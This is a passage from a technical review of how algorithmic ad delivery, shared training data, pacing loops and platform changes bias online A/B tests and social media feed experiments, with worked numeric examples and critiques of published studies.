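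Braun and Schwartz had called claims that particular settings guarantee balance "at best, conjecture". They cited a study by Orazi and Johnston, who optimized for reach but still got unbalanced audiences. Burtch and colleagues reply that Orazi and Johnston let Meta choose the placement, and that Facebook and Instagram have different users. This explanation is plausible, and the new evidence shows that settings can greatly reduce the sorting, but not that the sorting that remains is harmless.

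A threshold of 0.2 is lenient for this purpose. Suppose the standard deviation of people's chances of clicking is as large as the average chance. If the average chance differs by 0.2 standard deviations between the audiences of two identical ads, the ads' click rates will differ by 20%. A difference of 0.05 standard deviations would still change clicks by 5%, and a single comparison in the purpose-built test would miss a difference that small almost half the time. Burtch and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold comes from a different field and may not suit advertising.

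Outside researchers can check whether the arms are balanced only on age and gender. Burtch and colleagues advise them to look for t-statistics above 1.5 on these characteristics, because imbalance in the characteristics they can't observe tends to rise beyond that point. A t-statistic below 1.5 does not guarantee balance.

Reaching nearly everyone is a stronger safeguard because the algorithm can then leave out few people. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) tested how comments under a racial justice post affect the people who see it. They ran 72 ads for several weeks, reaching about a million Facebook users. The ads had equal budgets, launched at the same time and used a reach objective. By their most conservative estimate, they reached over 95% of the people in the areas they targeted. Opposing comments raised link clicks by 15% compared with no comments.

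The share of men differed by at most 0.3 percentage points between the control group and any other arm. With over 260,000 people per arm, even this small difference gives a t-statistic of roughly 2 in a simple comparison, which is above the recommended limit, so the size of the imbalance is more informative than its significance. The standardized difference is only 0.006, far too small to explain a 15% effect unless the hidden characteristics were much less balanced.

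### Which effect an ad test should measure

Burtch and colleagues call delivery part of the treatment. An advertiser who buys a campaign buys both the ad and the algorithm's choice of audience, and wants to know how they will perform together. Suppose that in the earlier example 100,000 people are eligible for each ad and 10,000 of them see it. The Numbers ad then brings in about 235 extra sign-ups and the Words ad about 200. The difference of 35 is a real effect of running one campaign instead of the other, because the lottery made the two groups of 100,000 alike.

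A psychologist who asks whether words persuade people better than numbers needs to compare the ads on the same audience, as does a company that wants to use the result elsewhere. The Words ad wins that comparison. Braun and Schwartz describe a large company that tests ideas online and then applies the results to television, where no algorithm will direct its ads to the Quants. They also accept that advertisers who stay on the same platform can keep using the standard tests. The two sides disagree mainly about which effect matters and how far careful settings can isolate the content, and less about what the tests measure.

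*Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) shows that academics sometimes want to measure the advertiser's effect too. The researchers ran 2,000 ads on X and defined their target as the effect of an ad's content given the audience that the platform selected for it. This is a legitimate target, but it means that an ad's high score partly reflects the audience the platform selected.

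Even for advertisers, a standard A/B test predicts the results of a full campaign only if the algorithm behaves the same way afterwards, and the algorithm keeps learning. Meta's tool also counts only conversions that it attributes to an ad, some of which would have happened anyway. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, used 2,226 randomized Meta experiments to test how well such measures predict the extra conversions per dollar that a campaign causes. A common industry measure, which credits the last ad clicked within seven days, accounted for only 19% of the variation between campaigns. It might do better at ranking two ads within one campaign, but an advertiser who cares about extra sales would be safer with a Lift test for each ad.

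Researchers often ignore these distinctions in published work. In *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used the platforms' tools. Most were presented as randomized experiments with causal findings, and this practice had not become much rarer over time. In UBC Sauder's *Facebook is constantly experimenting on consumers* (2025), David Hardisty, a co-author of the review, warns that an ad may get many clicks simply because it reached a small group that loves it. A company that redesigned its products to match might put off most of its customers.

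Biswas, Abell and Chacko report a study of this kind in their article on rounded design elements in online marketing. They planned to divide Google Ads impressions equally between rounded and angular ads, but the rounded ads received 65,495 and the angular ones 83,331. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, put the probability of such a split under random assignment at about 1 in 10^460. Unequal counts are a warning sign that assignment was not random, though equal counts would not show that the audiences were alike.

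A company can avoid the auction by testing a design on its own website, where random assignment decides which version each visitor sees. Kohavi and colleagues did this with square and rounded buttons on three sites, each with about two million users or more. The rounded buttons got an estimated 0.16% to 0.73% more clicks, and none of the three estimates was statistically significant. The original article had reported a 55% increase, but from a separate website test with only 919 visits, so its main problem was the small sample rather than divergent delivery.

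## Experiments whose arms share one training pool

Random assignment on a company's own website makes the two groups alike at the start, but they can still affect each other if one model learns from both. Suppose a video service gives half of its viewers extra recommendations of newly published videos. These viewers try many new videos, and the model learns from their clicks which ones are good. It then recommends those videos to everyone, so the control group also benefits from the extra recommendations given to the other half.

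Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias. Companies usually accept it because a single log of everyone's clicks is simple to maintain and splitting it leaves each model with less data (Jeunen, 2023, *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*). The bias can arise even if nobody retrains the ranking model during the test, because the model's inputs may include click counts or embeddings that the system keeps updating from everyone's data.

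### How a shared pool changes the measured difference

Brennan and colleagues model a person's outcome as the sum of three parts:

outcome = β(own algorithm) + δ(own algorithm) × M + sum over other people of [w × γ(own algorithm, other person's algorithm)]

The first part, β, is what the algorithm achieves by itself. M is the number of items it can recommend, and δ is its gain from each additional item. The weight w measures how much another person's data inform this person's recommendations, so it is large for people with similar tastes. γ(a, b) is the value to algorithm a of data that algorithm b produced.

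If W is the average total of a person's weights, the total effect of moving everyone from algorithm 0 to algorithm 1 is

[β(1) − β(0)] + M × [δ(1) − δ(0)] + W × [γ(1,1) − γ(0,0)]

When a coin toss assigns each person and both algorithms train on everyone's data, the measured difference has a bias of

W/2 × [γ(1,0) − γ(1,1) + γ(0,0) − γ(0,1)]

In an invented case with W = 1, viewers watch 30 minutes a day with the boost and 32 without it, leaving aside what the model learns from other people. The boost lowers viewing because many new videos are poor. Training on data from boosted viewers adds 6 minutes to anyone's viewing, and training on data from ordinary viewers adds 2. If everyone gets the boost, people watch 30 + 6 = 36 minutes. If nobody does, they watch 32 + 2 = 34, so the total effect of the boost is +2 minutes.

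In a test with equal groups, both algorithms train on a mixture of the two groups' data, which adds 4 minutes of viewing. Boosted viewers watch 34 minutes and the others watch 36. The test therefore shows an effect of −2 minutes, and the operator would probably reject a boost that would have increased viewing.

The −2 still measures the direct effect defined earlier, the loss from showing unproven videos while the model learns from ordinary data. The adaptive response is +4, but it cancels out of the comparison because both groups benefit equally from the mixed data. The comparison gives exactly −2 only if the data is equally useful to both algorithms.

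Only feedback between the two groups causes error. If boosted viewers' clicks improve later recommendations for boosted viewers, that improvement is part of the total effect. Contamination occurs when those clicks improve the control group's recommendations, or when the control group's data affect what boosted viewers see.

Sometimes the bias changes the size of the estimated effect but not its sign. If the boost's direct effect were +1, its total effect would be +5, but the test would show only +1. The test overstates the effect of a change that reduces exploration. If such a change adds 5 minutes directly but loses 4 because the data are less informative, the test shows +5 and the full launch delivers +1.

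### When the worse algorithm wins

Jeunen simulated this problem with five bandit algorithms that chose among 11 items with click rates between 5% and 15%. When the algorithms learned from pooled data, two greedy algorithms, which always pick the item that looks best so far, ranked in the top three. They benefited from the other algorithms' exploration without having to choose items that looked worse. When each algorithm learned only from its own choices, Thompson sampling, which explores more when it is less certain, ranked first, and a method that sometimes picks at random moved from last place to second.

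Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, work out when sharing data reverses the result of a comparison. They measure regret, the reward an algorithm loses compared with always choosing the best item. A greedy algorithm on its own can permanently settle on a bad item, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the length of the test. If it shares data with an algorithm that explores enough, its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs. The greedy algorithm then appears better although it is much worse. But if the worse algorithm's problem is that it explores too much, the estimated difference keeps the correct sign under data sharing for the main types of algorithm they study.

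Li and colleagues also propose a check that uses the gradual ramp-up most companies already do. If moving more people to the apparent winner lowers the average across all users, that algorithm is probably the worse one. In the invented case, boosted viewers watch 2 minutes less than the others at every stage, so the ordinary feed appears to win. Yet the overall average falls as people move to it, from 35.8 minutes when 90% of viewers have the boost to 35 when half do and 34.2 when 10% do. The stages take place in different weeks, however, so drift of a minute or two could hide or mimic this pattern.

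Shared data can also make an algorithm perform worse. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a test in which the new model uses information that the old one lacks. For example, the new model might use data on who is on a train and recommend short videos to those people, who like them. The old model is trained on the results without that data, so it recommends short videos too widely. In the simulation, pooling keeps the old model's click rate down for as long as the test lasts, which would exaggerate the new model's advantage. Training each model only on its own logs solves the problem but leaves each with a smaller sample.

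### Three ways to separate the arms

Brennan and colleagues compare three designs. In a data-diverted experiment, each algorithm trains only on data from its own group. In a cluster-randomized experiment, the operator assigns whole groups of similar people, such as countries, and the data stay pooled. In a user-corpus co-diverted experiment, the operator splits both the people and the items in half, and each half of the people can see only its own half of the items.

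Their formulas give these results for the boost. The cluster result assumes that 80% of the weight w lies between people in the same cluster. The result for the last design assumes that the full catalogue accounts for 4 of the boosted algorithm's 30 minutes and 2 of the ordinary algorithm's 32.

| Design | Boosted viewers | Other viewers | Measured effect | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch compared with no launch | 36 | 34 | +2 | 0 |
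| Individual assignment, pooled data | 34 | 36 | −2 | −4 |
| Data-diverted | 33 | 33 | 0 | −2 |
| Cluster-randomized | 35.6 | 34.4 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| User-corpus co-diverted | 31 | 32 | −1 | −3 |

Separating the data stops the contamination, but each algorithm then learns from half as much data as it would after a launch. The boosted algorithm loses 3 minutes as a result, compared with 1 for the ordinary one.

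Unequal groups make this worse. If only 10% of viewers get the boost, that group's model trains on a tenth of the data and the measured effect is −3.2, further from the truth than the pooled test's −2. The operator can instead compare two groups of 10% each and leave everyone else out, which gives −1.6. These figures assume the benefit is proportional to the amount of data. Extra data usually help less the more a model already has, so a large platform would probably lose less than in this example.

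Clusters let the algorithms keep all the data, and the only bias comes from links between clusters. If both algorithms benefit equally from the data, clusters have a smaller bias than separate data whenever more than half of the weight lies within clusters. If neither algorithm can use the other's data, the formulas give a smaller bias for clusters, however good or bad the clusters are. Brennan and colleagues say the result in this second case depends on whose data are more useful, but they compare the signed biases, not their sizes.

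Assigning whole clusters instead of individuals makes the estimate less precise. Brennan and colleagues expect the standard error to grow roughly with the square root of the number of people per cluster. With a million people in 200 countries, it would be about 71 times as large as with individual assignment. This is the worst case, in which everyone in a country behaves alike, but even a much smaller increase could hide a change of a few percent.

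Dividing the items as well as the people keeps the two groups from influencing each other through the same videos. It also halves each group's catalogue, which hurts the performance of an algorithm more if it is good at finding obscure videos. An operator who knows how performance depends on catalogue size could correct for the loss, but only if the same relationship holds for both algorithms.

### A simulation and a test across countries

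Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 periods, with 10 new items becoming available each period. After ten periods of random recommendations, they compared four algorithms in pairs. One always recommended what the user would like best, one recommended items at random, one recommended items similar to those the user had chosen, and one recommended what similar users had chosen. They measured how often users took up an item.

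All three designs reduced the bias for the pairs they tested. At the main setting, dividing users and items worked best and clustering worked least well, the reverse of the invented case above. In the worst cases, pooling inflated an algorithm's estimated take-up rate almost tenfold. An algorithm's estimate was often more accurate when the algorithm served more of the users, as expected if its advantage came from the other algorithm's exploration. The two designs that cut off data sometimes reversed the direction of the bias. Clustering did not, but its estimates were less precise. The best design therefore depends on the algorithms and the population, and a simulation with 100 users can't show which would work best for millions.

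The field evidence comes from a large industrial recommender that boosted recently published content in a 25% test randomized by country. People in different countries watch some of the same content, so the countries were imperfect clusters. Brennan and colleagues calculated each country's exposure to treated countries from how much its users engaged with the same content as users in those countries. They then compared engagement with recent content before and during the test.

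In the control countries, engagement with recent content rose more where exposure was higher. In the treated countries, exposure made almost no difference, perhaps because the boost already showed people there a lot of recent content. Leakage through the training data would produce this pattern.

Brennan and colleagues caution that this before-and-after analysis does not provide "fully rigorous well-identified evidence" on how much the bias would fall with better clusters. Some countries share a lot of content with the rest of the world, so they have high exposure whichever countries the lottery picks, and their interest in recent content might have risen anyway. The near-zero relationship in the treated countries is some evidence against this explanation. A stronger test would compare each country's actual exposure with its average exposure over many draws of the lottery. People could also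 have sent links across borders, which would spread the effect by a route other than the training data.

### Reweighting and filtering the shared data

An operator can also keep the usual random assignment and change how each model uses the pooled data. Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, trains two models on all the data but gives each record a different weight in each model. For this, a third model has to estimate the probability that a record with given features came from the treatment group. If p is the share of people in that group, the weights are:

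weight in the treatment model = estimated probability / p

weight in the control model = (1 − estimated probability) / (1 − p)

Suppose the groups are equal in size, and long videos make up 60% of recommendations in the treatment group and 40% in the control group. A long video in the pooled log then has a 60% chance of coming from the treatment group, so its weight in the treatment model is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. A short video's weight is 0.8. Half of the pooled records are long videos, and the weights raise their share to 60%, as if everyone had received the treatment. If the two groups' data look the same, all the weights are 1 and every record counts in full. Si proves that among all weights that recreate the right mix, these have the smallest average square, which should keep the variance low.

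When the intervention is something like a reminder, the third model must take into account the outcome as well as the features of the recommended video, because a reminder can change how long someone watches the same video.

Si tested the method in a simulation where two algorithms differed slightly in how they balanced finishing rates against viewing time. Each test had 1.28 million users, and Si ran 100 tests. These are the results for viewing time, in the simulation's units:

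| Training data | Bias | Standard deviation across tests | Typical error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | −0.059 | 0.009 | 0.060 | 7% |
| Separate data | +0.008 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 65% |
| Weighted data | −0.005 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 9% |

The typical error combines the first two columns. The last column comes from separate tests in which both groups had the same algorithm, so a correct analysis would find a difference in about 5% of them. On the other two metrics, the false-positive rate reached 94% with separate data and 45% with weighted data. Freezing both models during the test still left a bias of −0.047.

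The high rates arise because everyone in a group gets recommendations from the same model. If one model happens to train badly, all its users' outcomes shift together, but an ordinary significance test treats them as independent. Brennan and colleagues had expected estimates from separate data to be about as precise as those from pooled data, assuming that outcomes behave as if there were no interference. But in Si's simulation, separating the data made the estimates more than four times as variable. Operators who separate the data should therefore train several copies of each model on different users and use the variation between copies to judge significance.

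The simulation also favours reweighting because its models wrongly assumed that the same preferences drive viewing of long and short videos, so changing the mix of videos changed their predictions. A model with the right structure and enough data would make about the same predictions with either mix, so pooling would do less harm.

The newest production evidence comes from Dable, an advertising company in Seoul. Dable bids for advertising space in automated auctions, and its models choose both the ad and the bid. A training record exists only if the bid wins, so one model may learn from auctions that the other would have lost. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, filter the shared log instead of reweighting it. Before the treatment model trains, they show it each auction that the control model won and calculate two numbers:

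ad disagreement = number of ads the treatment model ranks above the chosen one / number of available ads

bid disagreement = amount by which the treatment model would have bid less / control model's bid

They keep the record only if both disagreements are below chosen limits. Suppose the treatment model would have ranked the chosen ad fourth of 30 and bid 8 cents instead of 10. The disagreements are 3/30 = 0.1 and 2/10 = 0.2. If both limits are 0.15, the bid disagreement is too large, and they discard the record because the treatment model might have lost that auction. A higher bid from the treatment model does not count as disagreement, because that bid would also have won.

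Oh and colleagues compared each method with a reference model that was free of interference. In simulation, some limits gave results closer to the reference than either pooling or separating the data. In Dable's live system, filtered training also came closer than both to the reference model's click rate and cost per click. The live result is valuable because most work on the problem relies on simulations, but it comes from one company, and the best limits varied with the setting. Finding the best limits requires a reference model, so the filter saves money only if the same limits keep working in later tests.

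### Correcting hotel rankings with past experiments

Two groups can also interfere with each other through what they buy. *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking Experiments* (Goli, Lambrecht and Yoganarasimhan, 2023) gives an example with two travellers and three hotels that each have one cheap room and one expensive room. The first algorithm lists the hotels as A, B, C and the second lists them as C, B, A. Travellers are most likely to consider the top hotel.

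After a full launch, both travellers get the first algorithm. The one who arrives second finds the cheap room at hotel A taken and may not book the expensive one. Each traveller makes 1.42 bookings on average. In a test, only one traveller gets the first algorithm. The other sees hotel C first, so the cheap room at A is more likely to be free, and the traveller who gets the first algorithm makes 1.56 bookings on average, about 10% more.

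Goli and colleagues call this indirect interference, because it works through room availability and prices. Interference is direct if a ranking algorithm uses total clicks or bookings from all groups as an input, which is closer to sharing a training pool. Their correction can handle both kinds, but direct interference requires additional assumptions.

The correction relies on hotel B, which is second on both lists. Its expected bookings in the test equal those after a full launch, because the other algorithm does not change how many people consider it. A platform that runs many tests can look for hotels whose ranking under one algorithm is close to their ranking across all the algorithms in the same test. Different hotels may qualify in different tests, and if every hotel, or one similar to it, qualifies in at least one, the results together show what a full launch would achieve.

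Goli and colleagues applied this to 43 million searches on a travel website between July 2014 and January 2015. The site ran 16 successive experiments, and they studied Genesis, one of the site's main algorithms. In the last experiment, the site gave Genesis a much larger share of users, and Genesis's click rate fell by about 11%. The two other algorithms that ran in both of the last two experiments showed no such drop.

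The typical click rate fell by about 44% among hotels that Genesis ranked very differently from the average of all the algorithms, where interference should be strongest, and by about 7% among the other hotels. Goli and colleagues then trained neural networks on data from the earlier experiments and predicted the results with this difference in ranking set to zero. They estimated that the second-to-last experiment had overstated clicks under a full launch by 15.2% and bookings by 28.5%, and that the last experiment had understated clicks by 3.4% and overstated bookings by 10.5%.

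The drop in clicks is good evidence of interference, but the size of the correction is less certain. The site never gave Genesis to all its users during this period, so nobody could compare the predictions with a real launch. The method also needs many past experiments with varied rankings, which a platform testing its first reminder wouldn't have.

### Pacing algorithms

Two groups with separate training data can still interfere through an algorithm that controls spending, like the bidding algorithm described earlier. Online shops can control sales in the same way to match their stock. These pacing algorithms make each session depend on earlier sessions.

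*Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) studies tests that randomize ads or sellers instead of viewers. Suppose better product descriptions make treated sellers' goods sell faster. The pacing algorithm then lowers those sellers' ranking scores, and control sellers take some of their places. After a full launch, every seller's score would fall, so their order would stay much the same. The drop in scores is part of the total effect, but the places that control sellers gain contaminate the comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove that the test understates the benefit under these conditions.

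Many platforms use a more careful design called counterfactual interleaving. It ranks each treated seller where they would appear if all sellers had the treatment, and each control seller where they would appear if none did. Zhu and colleagues show that this removes the bias when there is no pacing. With pacing, it still understates the treatment's benefit, because the scores it uses already reflect what each seller has sold during the test.

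They also report a live test at Tencent, where the feedback loop corrected predictions instead of pacing budgets. If an ad produced fewer clicks or sales than predicted, the system lowered its score for the rest of the day. A new version limited the size of these corrections. It had done better in simulations and preliminary tests, but in an interleaved test with 10% of ads in each group, it had 23% less advertising spending, 27% fewer views and 21% lower sales value.

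Zhu and colleagues looked for interference by calculating the new version's correction for ads in both groups. The average corrections should have stayed equal if both groups had accumulated the same thing during the day. They started the day almost equal, but by the end the treated ads' scores were clearly lower. The loop had therefore put the treated ads at a disadvantage that would not exist after a full launch. The check does not show how much of the 23% fall came from this disadvantage, and without a full launch nobody can tell whether the new version was better.

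## Social media studies in which the feed or its users changed during the test

Researchers at Tencent could inspect the feedback loop and recalculate its corrections for the ads in both groups. Outsiders who study social media can't do this, and even academics who work with a platform rarely control its algorithm. The feed and its users can therefore change during a study for reasons unrelated to the intervention.

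### Facebook's feed during the 2020 election

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, randomly assigned some Facebook users to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. The control group kept Facebook's ranking algorithm. The results, published in *Science* in 2023, showed that the chronological feed changed the political content people saw and made them less active on the platform, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

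The algorithm changed during Guess and colleagues' experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

To estimate their effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of links viewed on Facebook to count views of over a thousand news sources in the year around the experiment. They classified a source as untrustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that evaluates news outlets, rated its factual reporting as mixed or worse. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

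A rough calculation suggests that the algorithm would still have had an advantage without the emergency changes, but a smaller one. The untrustworthy share was 41% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes began on 3 November, they could have affected at most 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut the share by 24% on those days, they cut the average over the whole experiment by about 13%. Without them, the algorithmic feed's share would have been about 32% below the chronological feed's. Even if the 24% cut had applied on all 91 days, the ordinary algorithm's share would still have been 22% below.

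The calculation assumes that the two studies measured the same thing, but they didn't. Guess and colleagues counted a post as untrustworthy if it came from a user with at least two reports against them, whatever news source it linked to. The 24% is also a before-and-after comparison, so drift could have affected it. If election misinformation surged before the vote, its later return to normal would look like an effect of the emergency changes, while a surge after the vote would have hidden part of their effect. The published abstract of *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* describes the changes as having "systematically reduced the amount of misinformation in the control group". This is likely, but the data cover Facebook's users in general, and the dates when most of the 63 changes took effect are not public.

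Guess and colleagues replied that their randomization was still valid and that the changes affected only how far the results generalize. They and their critics can both be right. Randomization made the two groups alike, so the difference between them measures the effect of a chronological feed compared with whatever Facebook's algorithm served in those three months. But most readers wanted to know about Facebook's normal algorithm, and the control group got a mixture of that algorithm and its emergency versions. This violates the assumption that a treatment has no hidden versions.

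Randomization could not control for these changes as it does for ordinary drift, because a change to the ranking algorithm mainly affects people whose feeds use it.

People at Meta made these changes in response to the election, not the experiment, so the changes are not an adaptive response. But they create the same measurement problem as retraining that replaces the serving policy during a test. The experiment's average covers several policies, and readers can't tell from the average alone what any one of them would have done. Splitting the results by date would help, but this requires a dated record of the changes. Guess and colleagues registered their plans in advance, but platforms have no such practice for changes to their algorithms.

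### Switching X's algorithm on and off

An experiment that switches off an algorithm can also mislead if the algorithm's earlier effects persist. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this on X, formerly Twitter, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They studied 4,965 active users in the United States in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one.

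Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some chronological users therefore switched the algorithm on, and some algorithmic users switched it off. The others kept the feed they already had and served as the two control groups. These are the estimated effects, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
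|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility towards the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first three effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. For example, 25.2% of the people who switched it on considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

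The two effects have to be compared directly, like the two slopes in the sleep-reminder study. If the algorithm's effect on political views were fully reversible, the two numbers in the second row would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05 implied by the published p-values. That gives a p-value of about 0.004, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

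Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists than the chronological feed did, and some people began to follow these activists. Once they did, the activists' posts would also appear in their chronological feed.

The test used a browser extension that participants could install to save the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, including the one they were not using. Among people who had switched the algorithm on, about 24% of the posts in the chronological feed came from conservative accounts, compared with about 15% among people who had never left that feed, a difference of 9 percentage points. The groups did not differ in this way before the experiment.

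Someone who switches the algorithm off after seven weeks would therefore return to a feed with about 24% conservative accounts, compared with about 15% for someone who had never switched it on. Removing an algorithm does not recreate the situation of never having had it, and neither would restoring an old serving policy, because the policy takes the list of followed accounts as an input and that list would stay as it is.

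This matters for the Facebook experiment, which took the algorithm away from people who had already used it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these people kept seeing persuasive accounts the algorithm had led them to follow, which would help explain why their attitudes did not change. The suggestion is reasonable, but Facebook and X differ, and the X experiment can't show which accounts Facebook's users followed because of its algorithm. Still, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off can't rule out that its earlier use had an effect.

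The explanation is less certain than the difference. No group was assigned to switch the algorithm on and then off, so the 24% applies to a feed that people would have seen if they had switched back. Only 599 people supplied their feeds at the end, and most users had started on the algorithmic feed, so the comparison of chronological feeds uses a small sample.

The two halves of the experiment also contain different kinds of people. Chronological users had switched away from X's default feed. They were older, better educated and used X more often, and they may have cared more about controlling what they saw. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to make the halves similar in age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the difference remained, but reweighting can't correct for unmeasured personality traits. X could also have changed its algorithm during the seven weeks without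 telling anyone, as Meta did in 2020.

### Reranking a feed from outside the platform

A browser extension lets researchers change a feed themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,256 X users in the summer before the 2024 American election and reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the study in 2025 under the title *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

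X sends its feed to the browser in batches of about 35 posts. The extension intercepted each batch and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model checked the political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for violence against the other party. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The server then returned the batch in a new order. This process added a delay of about three seconds when the feed first opened.

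The study lasted ten days, and the feeds were unaltered for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts near the top. Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both effects are only just significant at the 5% level, but they are in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause.

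X's algorithm kept running throughout the experiment and could record what people did on the altered page. Suppose the extension moves a hostile post from third place to a position too far down for the person to reach. If X's training data still list the post in third place, the person will appear to have ignored it, and X may send fewer posts like it, which would add to the intervention's effect. If the data include only posts that appeared on the screen, the algorithm will have less information about the person's interest in such posts. The same distinction determined how different learning rules responded to break screens.

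It seems even more plausible that the algorithm learned during the second experiment. The extension inserted posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same political leaning. If a participant liked one, X's algorithm could correct an underestimate of that person's interest in similar posts. Luo and colleagues suppose that the Chinese recommender made the same kind of correction when the campaign boosted celebrity clips.

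Piccardi and colleagues could not freeze X's algorithm, but several features of the study limit the problem. The treatment lasted only seven days, and the 1,256 participants were too few to have much influence on a model that learns from all of X's users. The algorithm could still have responded to each participant's own history, but this report counts that response as part of the direct effect if the algorithm's rule stayed the same and only the history changed. The extension also reranked every new batch of posts, whichever posts X had included. Exposure to hostile posts in the first experiment was 91% lower in the treatment group than in the control group.

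The researchers also compared the groups' engagement and found no significant differences in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. This is weak evidence that X's algorithm had no change in behavior to learn from. In the first experiment, the treatment group spent 42.2 minutes a day on X and the control group 46.8 (p = 0.10), so a real drop of about 10% could have gone undetected. The algorithm can also learn from which posts people like, even if the number of likes stays the same.

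A more direct test would compare the batches that X sent to the two groups before the extension changed them. If X was responding to the altered engagement, the share of hostile posts in these batches should diverge between the groups over the seven days. The researchers' server received every batch in its original order, so it had the information for this test. In *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, Piccardi and colleagues recommend recording what people saw in place of the posts that the extension moved down. This record alone would not separate X's response from the extension's reordering, so researchers should store both the original and the altered feed.

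The guide also explains that the method cannot measure equilibrium effects, which would require changing the feeds of whole groups of connected people together. If X reranked everyone's feed, its models would train on the resulting data, and people who write hostile posts might write something else. The experiment therefore comes much closer to measuring the direct effect of reranking than the total effect of a full launch.

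A longer study does not remove this limitation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. These included some that promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties and one that added news from credible sources. Together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees.

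Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured equilibrium effects, because users take about three months to respond to a change in a platform and the study lasted longer than that. This is a good argument about people's habits, and it may also apply to the profiles that platforms keep of individual users. But fewer than 10,000 people, spread over several conditions, would hardly affect models that learn from a whole platform. Stray and colleagues expect the benefit would be larger if platforms adopted these rankings, partly because creators would have a reason to post different things. The experiment could not test this.

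The extension worked only on desktop computers. Participants who also used the apps on their phones saw the ordinary feed there, and the platforms could learn from both, which would probably weaken any response to the altered feed. Daily desktop use rose by 0.32 minutes on X but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. The platforms' algorithms may have contributed to this difference, as may differences in the platforms' users and posts.

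### Users who try to teach the algorithm

When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing. People who don't notice a change have little reason to deliberately alter their behaviour in response. But operators often announce their changes, and users who know that an algorithm is learning from them may try to influence what it learns.

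Cen and colleagues designed their music-player experiment to detect this behaviour, which they call strategization. They analysed data from 657 of the 750 participants, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Each person listened to music for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The player chose the songs at random.

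Half of the participants expected personalized recommendations at the end of the experiment, while the other half believed that the study was about the music tastes of the general population. Independently of this split, before the second session, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another third that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information about how it learned.

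In the second session, people told about likes and dislikes rated 2.9 more songs than people told about neither, and people told about listening time rated 3.0 fewer (the standard error is 0.7 for both estimates). Expecting personalized recommendations led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and listen to each song for roughly 18% less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment during the session to provide more information about their tastes.

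Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time rated fewer songs, although their instructions did not mention ratings. This reply is not decisive, because telling people that one signal matters more implies that the others matter less. The pause, back and scroll controls provide better evidence, because no instruction mentioned them and people who expected recommendations used them 6.9 more times. But a ten-minute session with an unfamiliar player can't show how long such behaviour lasts on a service that people use every day.

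On a real platform, an operator could easily mistake these changes for an algorithm's response. Cen and colleagues know that the songs had not become worse, because the player chose them at random. If a music service saw the same rises in skips and likes after announcing a new feature, its operator might conclude from the skips that retraining had damaged the recommendations, or from the likes that it had improved them. Both conclusions would be wrong if the announcement had only made people more eager to teach the algorithm.

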